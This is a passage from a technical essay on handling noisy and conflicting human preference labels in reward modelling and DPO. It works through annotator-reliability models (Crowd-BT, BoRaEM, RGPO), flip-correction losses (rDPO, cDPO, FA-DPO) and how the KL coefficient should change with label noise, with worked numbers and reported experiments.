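| Brier floor if it doesn't | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the discrepancy rule keeps the prior guess that all answers are equally good. That is reasonable for a single shared reward, which can't match both groups' preferences. But calling the disagreement "noise" would be wrong, because every choice was deliberate and predictable, and the label would hide a conflict of values.

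The harm is greater when the groups are unequal. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, single labels look just like those of the careless group above. In both cases, the fitted reward difference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy favours the majority's answer by about 58 to 1. This is a good result if the 40% of labels favouring long answers are mistakes, but if they reflect a minority's considered preference, the policy almost never gives that minority what it wants.

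According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one of RLHF's unstated assumptions is that aggregating annotators who disagree recovers a true signal. Here there is no single signal to recover, so someone has to decide what the reward should represent, however precise the noise estimates are. Liu and colleagues list several candidates, including an average over everyone, a separate reward for each subgroup or person, and a robust aggregate.

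Using several reward functions doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward components on crowdsourced comparisons of simulated robot movements and mixes them for each movement. The mixture had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task. But its weights depend on the movement and not on the annotator, so a movement gets the same reward even for two people with opposite tastes.

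### A threshold for each source

When noise varies across the data, the usual remedy in inverse problems is to divide each squared residual by its own noise variance. Each term then has an expected value of 1 for the true solution, so the threshold for their average is also 1. In the example with losses of 0.12 and 0.21, dividing each loss by its floor gives 1.33 and 0.88. These average 1.10, so the weighted rule rejects a fit that the unweighted rule accepted. The weighted rule would still accept losses of 0.10 and 0.213, because underfitting in one group can offset overfitting in the other.

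A stricter remedy keeps a separate discrepancy for each source. Holler, Huber and Knoll (2018), in *Coupled regularization with multiple data discrepancies*, study problems that minimize

penalty on f + Σᵢ cᵢ × (mismatch with source i).

Each weight cᵢ serves as 1/α for one source. The paper's main application combines magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with positron emission tomography (PET), using a squared distance for MRI and a KL divergence for PET.

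They show that using the same weighting rule for both sources can weaken the guarantee for the cleaner one. Suppose the noise shrinks like δ in one source and like δ² in the other, and each weight is 1 divided by the square root of its source's noise. The guaranteed bound on the mismatch in the cleaner source then shrinks only like δ^1.5, because the noisier source limits it. Weights that account for both noise levels make the bound shrink like δ². If one source becomes exact while the other stays noisy, the exact data become a constraint that the solution must satisfy. The theorems assume known noise levels and describe what happens as noise vanishes, but adding more pairs with single labels doesn't make the noise vanish.

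For preference data, a developer could compare each group's Brier loss with that group's own floor, which would also expose a conflict of values. If two groups with opposite tastes label the same pair and the model predicts q, their losses are (1 − q)² and q², which average at least 0.25. Both floors are zero, so no choice of weights meets both thresholds. The pooled rule would have accepted the prior guess without revealing the conflict.

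Weights also matter when annotators vote on the same pair. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that it is right. This is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a careless one who is right 60% of the time. If one careful annotator chooses A and two careless ones choose B, a majority vote picks B, but the weighted total favours A by 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, which gives A an 80% probability of being the better answer.

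These weights are right for deciding which answer is better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a noisier annotator can be more useful for learning how much better it is. Someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about the size of the gap, whereas occasional mistakes suggest that it is small. If the true reward difference is 2, a label from an annotator with reliability λ = 1 gives nearly five times as much statistical information about the size of the gap as one with λ = 3. The paper's method requires knowing each annotator's reliability in advance.

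### Learning reliability along with the rewards

Usually nobody knows the annotators' reliability. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which estimates it together with the item scores. Write Δ for the reward difference between answers A and B, and ε for the annotator's flip rate. The chance of choosing A is

(1 − ε) × σ(Δ) + ε × σ(−Δ).

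An annotator with a flip rate ε of 0 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with a rate of 0.5 answers at random, and one with a rate of 1 reverses every choice. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the flip rates.

With sparse comparisons the scores can become infinite, as they did after three wins out of three. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) describes how Crowd-BT prevents this. It adds an imaginary item and a perfect annotator, who compares that item twice with each real item, so that each wins once. These comparisons connect every item to every other in both directions, which satisfies Ford's condition for finite scores.

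In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) object that Crowd-BT has no convergence guarantee and needs pairs with known answers to set its starting values. Their method, BoRaEM, gives each annotator a reliability λ between −1 and 1 and sets the chance of choosing A over B to σ(λΔ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's. The two models differ on obvious pairs. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator with a 10% flip rate gets 10% of pairs wrong however large Δ is, while under BoRaEM the error rate of any annotator with a positive λ falls toward zero as Δ grows.

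BoRaEM is an expectation–maximization algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. It adds a hidden variable to each comparison that makes the logistic loss quadratic. Write d for the winner's current reward minus the loser's. The steps are:

1. For each comparison, set x = λd and compute κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 if x = 0. This is the expected value of the hidden variable.
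2. With the rewards fixed, set each annotator's λ to the sum of d over their comparisons, divided by twice the sum of κd².
3. With the reliabilities fixed, solve a system of linear equations for the rewards and shift them to average zero. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
4. Rescale the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, adjust the reliabilities to compensate, and return to step 1.

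The rescaling fixes the arbitrary scale that reward and reliability share. Suppose an annotator picks the response with the higher current reward in nine of ten comparisons, and the two rewards differ by 1 in each comparison. Starting from λ = 1, and ignoring the limits on λ, the first update raises λ to 1.73. With the rewards held fixed, λ approaches 2.20 over further rounds. If the annotator picks the higher-reward response in only six of ten comparisons, λ approaches 0.41. These two values are the log-odds weights from the voting example.

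An annotator who picks the higher-reward response in all ten comparisons gets an infinite reliability estimate λ. An annotator with a flip rate of 10% will do this 35% of the time, so reliability needs regularization as much as the rewards do. Shejole and colleagues use a Gaussian prior on the reliabilities and a mild squared penalty on the rewards.

Their theory shows that the likelihood rises at every round and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, but not that the estimated reliabilities approach the true ones. A further theorem shows that each refit comes close to its best possible value, up to an approximation error, but it requires severe conditions. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so no choice can be predicted correctly more than 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be at least a constant times the number of annotators times the number of items. With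 the constants in the proof, this means more than two million labels per annotator for every item. The theorem also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, which limits each person to fewer distinct pairs than there are items.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In one dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and the true ages were known. In the other, 624 people compared the difficulty of reading passages. The accuracy figures are the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly:

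| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Labels per annotator, on average | 61 | 19 |
| Comparisons per item, on average | 55 | 50 |
| Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed on obvious pairs. Reliability mattered more when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all annotators, who chose at random, always picked the same side, or inverted their answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods held up best.

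The ability to handle inverted answers is dangerous when annotators' values conflict. An annotator with stable, opposite tastes gets a negative λ, so the method treats that person as adversarial and counts each choice as evidence for the rejected option. In the 60–40 example, the method would reverse the minority's labels and find almost perfect agreement. With a 50–50 split, reversing the signs of all the rewards and reliabilities fits the data equally well, so the starting values or the prior determine which half is treated as adversarial.

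### Confusion matrices before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which estimates reliability from the annotators' votes alone, before any policy training. RGPO assumes that each pair has a hidden true verdict (A is better, B is better, or the two tie). Each annotator has a 3 × 3 confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each recorded verdict for each true one. The matrix can therefore distinguish an annotator who often errs from one who avoids taking sides.

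The estimation alternates between two steps. One step uses the votes and the current matrices to compute the probability that each verdict is the true one. The other updates the matrices by counting how often each annotator gave each verdict, weighted by those probabilities. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the diagonal entries in their matrix.

RGPO then drops the pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie and trains with DPO on the rest, weighting each pair by how much the annotators who took a side agree. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair that equally reliable annotators split three to two gets 0.51. The underlying agreement scores for these pairs are much further apart, at 1 and 0.03, and using those scores directly as weights gave worse results.

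Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. With Llama-3-8B, it raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although two other scores rose by about one point.

Much of the benefit seems to come from recognizing ties. The method treats 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple aggregation. Just removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, which achieved about half of RGPO's gain. Weighting the pairs without re-estimating the verdicts gave a win rate of 42.5%, lower than plain DPO's.

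The reliability scores averaged 0.65. Those under 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so they are weak evidence of how careful those people were. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute, although labels in the same position may come from different people.

### One weight for every label

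Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) doesn't need annotator identities, because it gives every label its own weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Crowd-BT formula but let the flip probability differ between comparisons. If the policy's implicit reward gives the recorded choice probability q, the modelled probability of the label is

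wq + (1 − w)(1 − q).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses it. If every label had a free weight, the model could fit any set of labels, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit and then alternates between updating the weights and the policy.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose the true reward difference d is known and a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed. The best guess about whether it was reversed is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% at a difference of 2.2. Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires differences on the order of ln n, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels. At that size, a Bradley–Terry annotator would choose the worse answer about once in 20,000 comparisons.

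In simulations where only clear-cut labels were reversed, the method found 95% of the reversals and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels. It did much worse when reversals depended on a feature unrelated to quality. In that case, the angle between the estimated and true reward weights was 0.57 radians, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.15 for a fit to the correct labels. Bias towards a feature distorts the first fit, which the method then uses to identify reversed labels.

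Luo and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some at random. A reward model judged the answers against those of DPO trained on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

Here the method found only about 30% of the reversed labels and flagged 11% to 13% of the unreversed ones. Its consistency theorems also don't cover these settings. A competing method that spread its correction evenly over reversed and unreversed labels had almost the same average win rate, 54.0% against 54.1%. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed. Identifying the wrong labels can't explain most of the gain, and weaker fitting may explain much of it.

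### How many labels per annotator?

If the right answers were known, 19 labels from an annotator would be enough to estimate a 10% flip rate with a standard error of 7 percentage points, or a 40% flip rate with a standard error of 11. With 61 labels, the standard errors fall to 4 and 6 points. Such estimates can separate careful annotators from careless ones but can't rank people within each group. Asking annotators to label the same pair twice is less efficient because either label can be wrong. Each person would have to repeat about 50 pairs to separate the two groups' self-disagreement rates, 18% and 48%, by more than three standard errors.

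Without known answers, annotators have to overlap. On clear-cut pairs with independent errors, two people's agreement rate satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

Three annotators' flip rates can be calculated from how often each two of them agree, if all three share pairs and most of them are right more often than wrong. Two annotators are too few, because their single agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown flip rates. For example, if two careful annotators agree on 82% of their shared pairs and each agrees with a careless one on 58%, the flip rates are 10% for each careful annotator and 40% for the careless one.

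The amount of overlap matters because 58% is close to the 50% that random answers would produce. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the careless annotator is hard to distinguish from a spammer. With 400, it falls to 2.5 points. In a large pool, an annotator's overlaps with many colleagues can be combined, so no two people need to share that many pairs.

Language-model preference data often have only one label per pair, and the same answer rarely appears in more than one pair. Annotators can then be compared only through the reward model, which uses similar pairs to predict what each of them should have chosen. An annotator's estimated reliability therefore measures how well they agree with the reward model.

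### Can the estimates supply a threshold?

Because of that dependence, the discrepancy rule fails if reliability and reward come from the same fit. Suppose an annotator labelled 60 pairs with equal reward differences, and the reward model agrees with 45 of the labels. The estimated accuracy is 75%, which implies a Brier floor of 0.1875. The model's loss on those labels is also 0.1875, so it passes. If further training makes the model agree with 57 labels, the estimated accuracy rises to 95%, and the floor and the loss both fall to 0.0475. The model passes again, although it may only have memorized the annotator's mistakes.

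Cross-entropy has the same problem for any mix of reward differences. Earlier, a squared penalty put the training loss below the model's implied floor by α‖w‖². If λ has no penalty and minimizes the annotator's loss, this gap is zero. Even a reward model with random scores passes this check, because λ is then near zero and both the loss and the floor are near 0.693. A prior on λ changes the numbers but doesn't add outside information about the noise. Giving each label its own weight makes the problem worse, because the method can attribute to noise the labels that the model fails to fit.

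One option is to fit the reward model on some pairs and estimate annotators' reliability on others, but these estimates count the model's errors as the annotators'. Suppose the model ranks 85% of the new pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent of the annotators'. A careful annotator with a true flip rate of 10% would then agree with the model only 78% of the time, so the flip rate would appear to be 22%. This would raise the estimated floor from 0.09 to 0.17 and make the rule stop too early, which at least errs on the side of caution.

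Comparing votes on pairs that several annotators judged is a better way to estimate each annotator's noise, because agreement between annotators doesn't depend on how closely the reward model fits. RGPO's first stage uses such votes to estimate confusion matrices, which could in principle supply a separate threshold for each annotator or group. A bias that everyone shares would still count as reliability, and a minority's stable taste would still count as error. Telling stable taste from error requires asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again, as well as comparing different annotators' votes.

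Standard reward model training doesn't use annotators' identities, so it doesn't require these individual estimates. They are needed only if training treats annotators differently, for instance by giving careful ones more weight.

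## Is it better to correct for label noise than to fit less closely?

The discrepancy rule uses a noise estimate to decide when to stop fitting. A developer could instead build the estimate into the loss to try to cancel the noise. This makes sense if labels sometimes record the opposite of what the annotator intended and the developer knows how often this happens.

### How flips shrink the rewards

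Let p be the chance that an annotator intends to choose answer A, and suppose that every label has the same flip rate ε. The chance that a label records A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

If annotators prefer a response with probability 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Ordinary training fits this recorded probability, not the intended one. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show this for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. DPO's best-fitting reward difference is the log-odds of the recorded probability, so in this example the flips reduce it from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

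| True reward difference | Fitted, 10% flips | Fitted, 20% flips | Fitted, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Large reward differences shrink the most, because the recorded probability can never exceed 1 − ε. Multiplying all the fitted rewards by one number therefore can't restore the true ones. Flips also stop the differences from adding up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks each difference to 0.99. The difference of 4 between A and C shrinks to 1.32, but the two smaller differences add up to 1.97, so no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

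More labels would only make the estimate of the 74% more precise. Regularization doesn't help either, because a penalty on reward size pulls the difference even closer to zero. The discrepancy rule wouldn't detect the problem, because a model that predicts 74% has an expected Brier loss of 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192, which is exactly the floor for the recorded labels.

Shrinkage preserves the order of the answers as long as ε is below one half and the same for every pair. It is therefore harmless when a developer only wants to pick the best of several candidates, but it changes a policy that weights answers by e^(r/β).

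### Cancelling the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, rewrite the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Write ℓ(recorded) for the ordinary loss on a label as it stands and ℓ(reversed) for the loss on the opposite label. The aim is to find weights a and b for which a × ℓ(recorded) + b × ℓ(reversed) equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the intended label. A flip makes the two losses trade places, so the weights must satisfy

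(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0.

Solving these equations gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(recorded) − ε × ℓ(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

If 20% of labels are flipped, the loss for the recorded label gets a weight of 4/3 and the loss for the opposite label gets −1/3. When 74% of the labels favour A, the average weight on the loss for "A is better" is 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9, which is the intended probability. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

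Another option is to put the flips into the prediction. If the model gives the recorded label probability q, the loss becomes

−ln[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)].

This is the Crowd-BT formula with a known flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that its average differs from the average of the clean loss, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that both losses have the same minimizer, given unlimited data and the right flip rates. With a 20% flip rate, for example, the model has to predict 90% for the intended labels to predict 74% for the recorded ones.

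Label smoothing resembles these corrections but has the opposite effect, further shrinking a reward difference that the flipped labels have already shrunk. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, uses the loss (1 − ε) × ℓ(recorded) + ε × ℓ(reversed), with a plus sign and no division. In the example, it lowers the fitted probability from 74% to 64% and the reward difference from 1.05 to 0.59.

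Smoothing is really a form of regularization, and it helps when labels are few. The table shows the best-fitting reward difference for one pair when the developer sets ε to 20%:

| Labels favouring A | Ordinary loss | Smoothing (cDPO) | Correction (rDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 74% | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | infinite |
| 100% | infinite | 1.39 | infinite |

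A pair with a single label is always in the last row. In that row, the ordinary loss approaches zero as the difference grows, but the rDPO loss falls without limit, because the negative weight keeps rewarding the model for making the reversed label less probable. The correction therefore worsens the problem of three wins out of three, and it needs a penalty or a stopping time even more than ordinary training does. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by assuming that the parameters are bounded.

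The two corrections also treat suspicious labels differently. In ordinary training, each label pushes on the reward difference with strength 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives the recorded label. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 1/3 at 20% flips, so it keeps pushing even when q reaches 1. If q is only 5%, the strength is 0.95 in ordinary training and 1.28 in rDPO, but 0.12 if the flips are part of the prediction. Including the flips reduces the strength because the label is probably a mistake, whereas rDPO increases it and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

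### What the correction costs

Flips at rate ε multiply the distance between p and 50% by 1 − 2ε, much as a linear map multiplies a pattern by its singular value. The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, so it amplifies random error, as other inversions do. For a label with an intended reward difference of 2.20, flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 1.5 at a 20% flip rate and 5.4 at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for rDPO that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. To match DPO on clean labels, rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. The bound on the policy's reward applies to policies built from fixed features and requires the reference policy's answers to cover those features well.

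With few labels, correcting for noise can do more harm than good. Suppose a developer estimates p for one pair from the share of labels that favour A. If p = 0.9 and ε = 20%, the uncorrected estimate is too low by 0.16 on average. The correction removes this bias but makes the random error 1.67 times as large, so it reduces the expected squared error only with 14 or more labels. If ε = 40%, it takes at least 58 labels. If p = 0.6 and ε = 20%, the bias is only 0.04, and correcting it reduces the expected squared error only with 274 or more labels. A reward model faces the same trade-off, but needs fewer labels per pair because it pools information across pairs.

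### When the flip rate is wrong

The correction is sensitive to ε, and much more so in one direction. Suppose again that p = 0.9 and the true flip rate is 20%:

| Flip rate the developer assumes | Corrected probability | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | 100% | infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the preference and soon makes it infinite. For this pair, assuming a rate of only 10% would give an infinite difference if no labels were actually flipped. Estimates for real data are far too imprecise to avoid these errors. For HH-RLHF, two methods gave rates of 25% and 39%.

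Repeated labels don't reveal the flip rate, because they measure only total disagreement. Two labels on a pair agree equally often whether p is 0.74 with no flips or 0.9 with 20% flips. The total is enough for the discrepancy rule, but the correction requires knowing how much of it comes from flips. It is best to measure flips on pairs so obvious that nobody would intend the wrong choice, because every contrary label there is a flip.

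Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, and they suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. But the held-out labels contain flips too, so a model that predicts 74% has a lower held-out loss than one that correctly predicts 90%. To compare models fairly, the developer must first convert each model's predictions into probabilities of the recorded labels.

### Tests on deliberately flipped labels

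Xu and colleagues made flips depend on the text. They built a random rule from features such as answer length and reversed every label whose score under the rule passed a threshold. Their method, FA-DPO, puts the flips into the prediction and uses logistic regression on features of the pair to estimate a separate flip rate for each one. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer on unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback:

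| Model | Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

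rDPO assumes one flip rate for all pairs, and at 40% it did worse than plain DPO on two of the three models. On Pythia-1B it did worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the rule reverses nearly all labels of a certain kind, so most labels of that kind are wrong, and rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction.

FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test favours it because a rule based on text features produced the flips, and FA-DPO estimated them with a similar rule restricted to length features. The method also depends on a warm-up that trains the flip model first, using what the policy learns early in training. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

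Qu and colleagues flipped labels uniformly at random and trained Llama-2-7B on two datasets, TL;DR summaries and HH dialogues. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and 2 means that the method won every comparison:

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
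| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Fixed weights | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Here rDPO's correction beat both DPO and smoothing every time. But the fixed weights, which don't use a flip rate, beat rDPO at 20% and 30% flips. They multiply each pair's loss by the probability that the current policy gives the recorded label. rDPO was ahead only at 40%. Some of its gain over DPO may also come from pushing harder on every label, which can move the policy further from the reference policy.

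The learned weights come from Qu and colleagues' own method, which trains a small network to weight the pairs so that the policy's preferences stay the same when software translates a prompt into Chinese and back. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

### Does correction add anything to early stopping?

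Pan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because all their methods, including the uncorrected baseline, used early stopping. They flipped training labels for single answers and measured squared error on unaltered test labels. A standard correction that puts estimated flip rates into the prediction reduced the error by 3% to 7% across three datasets. Their own method, SelectiveRM, reduced it by 11% to 36%.

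SelectiveRM discards labels instead of correcting them. It matches recorded labels with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves the worst-fitting labels unmatched. It worked best when the share of labels kept was roughly one minus the noise rate, so it also benefits from a noise estimate. It fails if wrong labels agree with one another, as they would if annotators shared a bias.

Regularization can also work well without using a flip rate. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from non-negative factors and use a prior that pushes most of them toward zero. They trained Gemma-2B on 40,000 comparisons with 10% to 40% label noise. At 40% noise, the method improved on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as that model did at 10% to 20% noise.

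The same approach also reduced length bias, which a uniform flip rate can't describe. On test pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The study also used label smoothing as a baseline. Without added noise, it changed accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source by at most 0.6 percentage points across two models and two training sizes.

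Finer labels can also help. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learn the reward differences that separate one grade from the next. Shifting every label by one grade hardly affected a Llama-3.1-8B reward model, with average benchmark scores between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Replacing 25% of the labels with random grades didn't lower performance either. This is milder than flipping 25%, because only three of the seven grades favour the wrong answer. It is equivalent to flipping about 11% of the labels and turning some others into ties.

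### Earlier tests

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction under nearly ideal conditions. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for DPO with the correction (rDPO), 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing (cDPO). DPO on the clean labels also reached 0.99. Although smoothing hurt DPO, it helped when they used a separate reward model, where the average reward was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

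Another 2024 method, ROPO (robust preference optimization), avoids estimating ε by adding a term proportional to 1 − q to the DPO loss. With uniform flips, this term averages ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − q). For every ε below one half, that average is lowest at q = 1 for whichever answer the majority prefers, so the best q under this term depends on which answer is better but not by how much. The DPO part of the loss still responds to the size of the preference, but it brings back the shrinkage. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 40% of labels reversed, ROPO was more accurate than DPO by 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points on UltraFeedback and by 3.4 points on HH_Golden.

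*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives a reason not to judge these methods by their fitted probabilities alone. Its labels are probabilities from a language model, such as a 70% chance that response A is better. cDPO fits these probabilities directly. The paper's method, GDPO, multiplies the reward difference by 2p − 1, where p is the labeled probability, so pairs labeled close to 50% have almost no influence.

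On a dataset of everyday plans, cDPO predicted preferences more accurately on average than DPO or GDPO. Yet its plans beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for DPO and 72% for GDPO. The paper's explanation is that the policy always outputs its most probable text. A policy that fits the preferences accurately may still give the highest probability to a mediocre answer that is common in the data.

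### Uniform flips and real mistakes

Random flips are a good model of misclicks and of software that swaps two answers, but a poor model of hesitation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the worse answer 45% of the time when the reward difference is 0.2 but only 5% of the time when it is 3. The ordinary loss already accounts for these choices, so treating them as flips counts the same noise twice.

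Errors beyond those in the Bradley–Terry model may also concentrate on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are close, with p = 0.6 and a flip rate of 40%, and the other half are obvious, with p = 0.95 and no flips. The average flip rate is 20%. Correcting every pair for a 20% flip rate raises the estimate of p for the close pairs from 0.52 to only 0.53, well short of 0.6. It also makes the fitted reward difference on the obvious pairs infinite, even though none of their labels were flipped.

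The experiments can't show this problem, partly because researchers remove pairs with similar scores from the data. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, and Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less. This makes the original labels more trustworthy, but it removes the pairs that real annotators are most likely to get wrong.

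Flipping the labels on obvious pairs probably also exaggerates the harm from noise, because it trains the model to prefer a much worse answer, while a wrong label on a near-tie does little damage. It makes methods that look for wrong labels seem better than they are, since a label that contradicts a large reward difference is easier to spot.

### Correcting and regularizing together

A developer can combine the correction with regularization. The correction removes a bias that regularization can't, and regularization limits the random error that the correction increases. The safest flip rate to assume is the one measured on obvious pairs, or slightly less. The version that includes flips in the prediction is also safer than rDPO, because the loss in that version can't fall below zero.

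The discrepancy rule still works with this version if the developer compares the recorded labels with their predicted probabilities, (1 − 2ε)q + ε, where q is now the model's probability for the intended choice. The floor estimated from double labels stays the same because it also describes recorded labels.

If annotators mislabel only 5% of obvious pairs, correcting for the noise makes little difference. Leaving it uncorrected shrinks a reward difference of 2.20 to 1.82. A model trained with the correction needs about 23% more labels to be as accurate as one trained on clean labels.

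## Should noisier labels mean a stronger pull toward the reference policy?

Once a developer has fitted a reward model, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats this formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence that counts less as β grows. This interpretation suggests using a larger β when labels are noisier, which is right in a simple case, but in other cases the best β can stay the same or even be smaller.

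### Shrinking noisy scores

Suppose that the reward model's score for an answer is its true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero. Among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, let the true rewards also be Gaussian, with variance v, and let the errors have variance s. An answer with an unusually high score has probably had a lucky error, so the best estimate of its reward lies closer to the average:

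best estimate = average + [v/(v + s)] × (score − average).

The policy objective is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the highest expected value uses these estimates in place of the scores. The average is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels. What remains is the factor v/(v + s), and multiplying every score by it has the same effect as replacing β with

β × (1 + s/v).

If s is half of v, a β of 0.10 becomes 0.15. When two answers' scores differ by 0.3, the policy then shifts the odds between them by a factor of 7.4 instead of 20.

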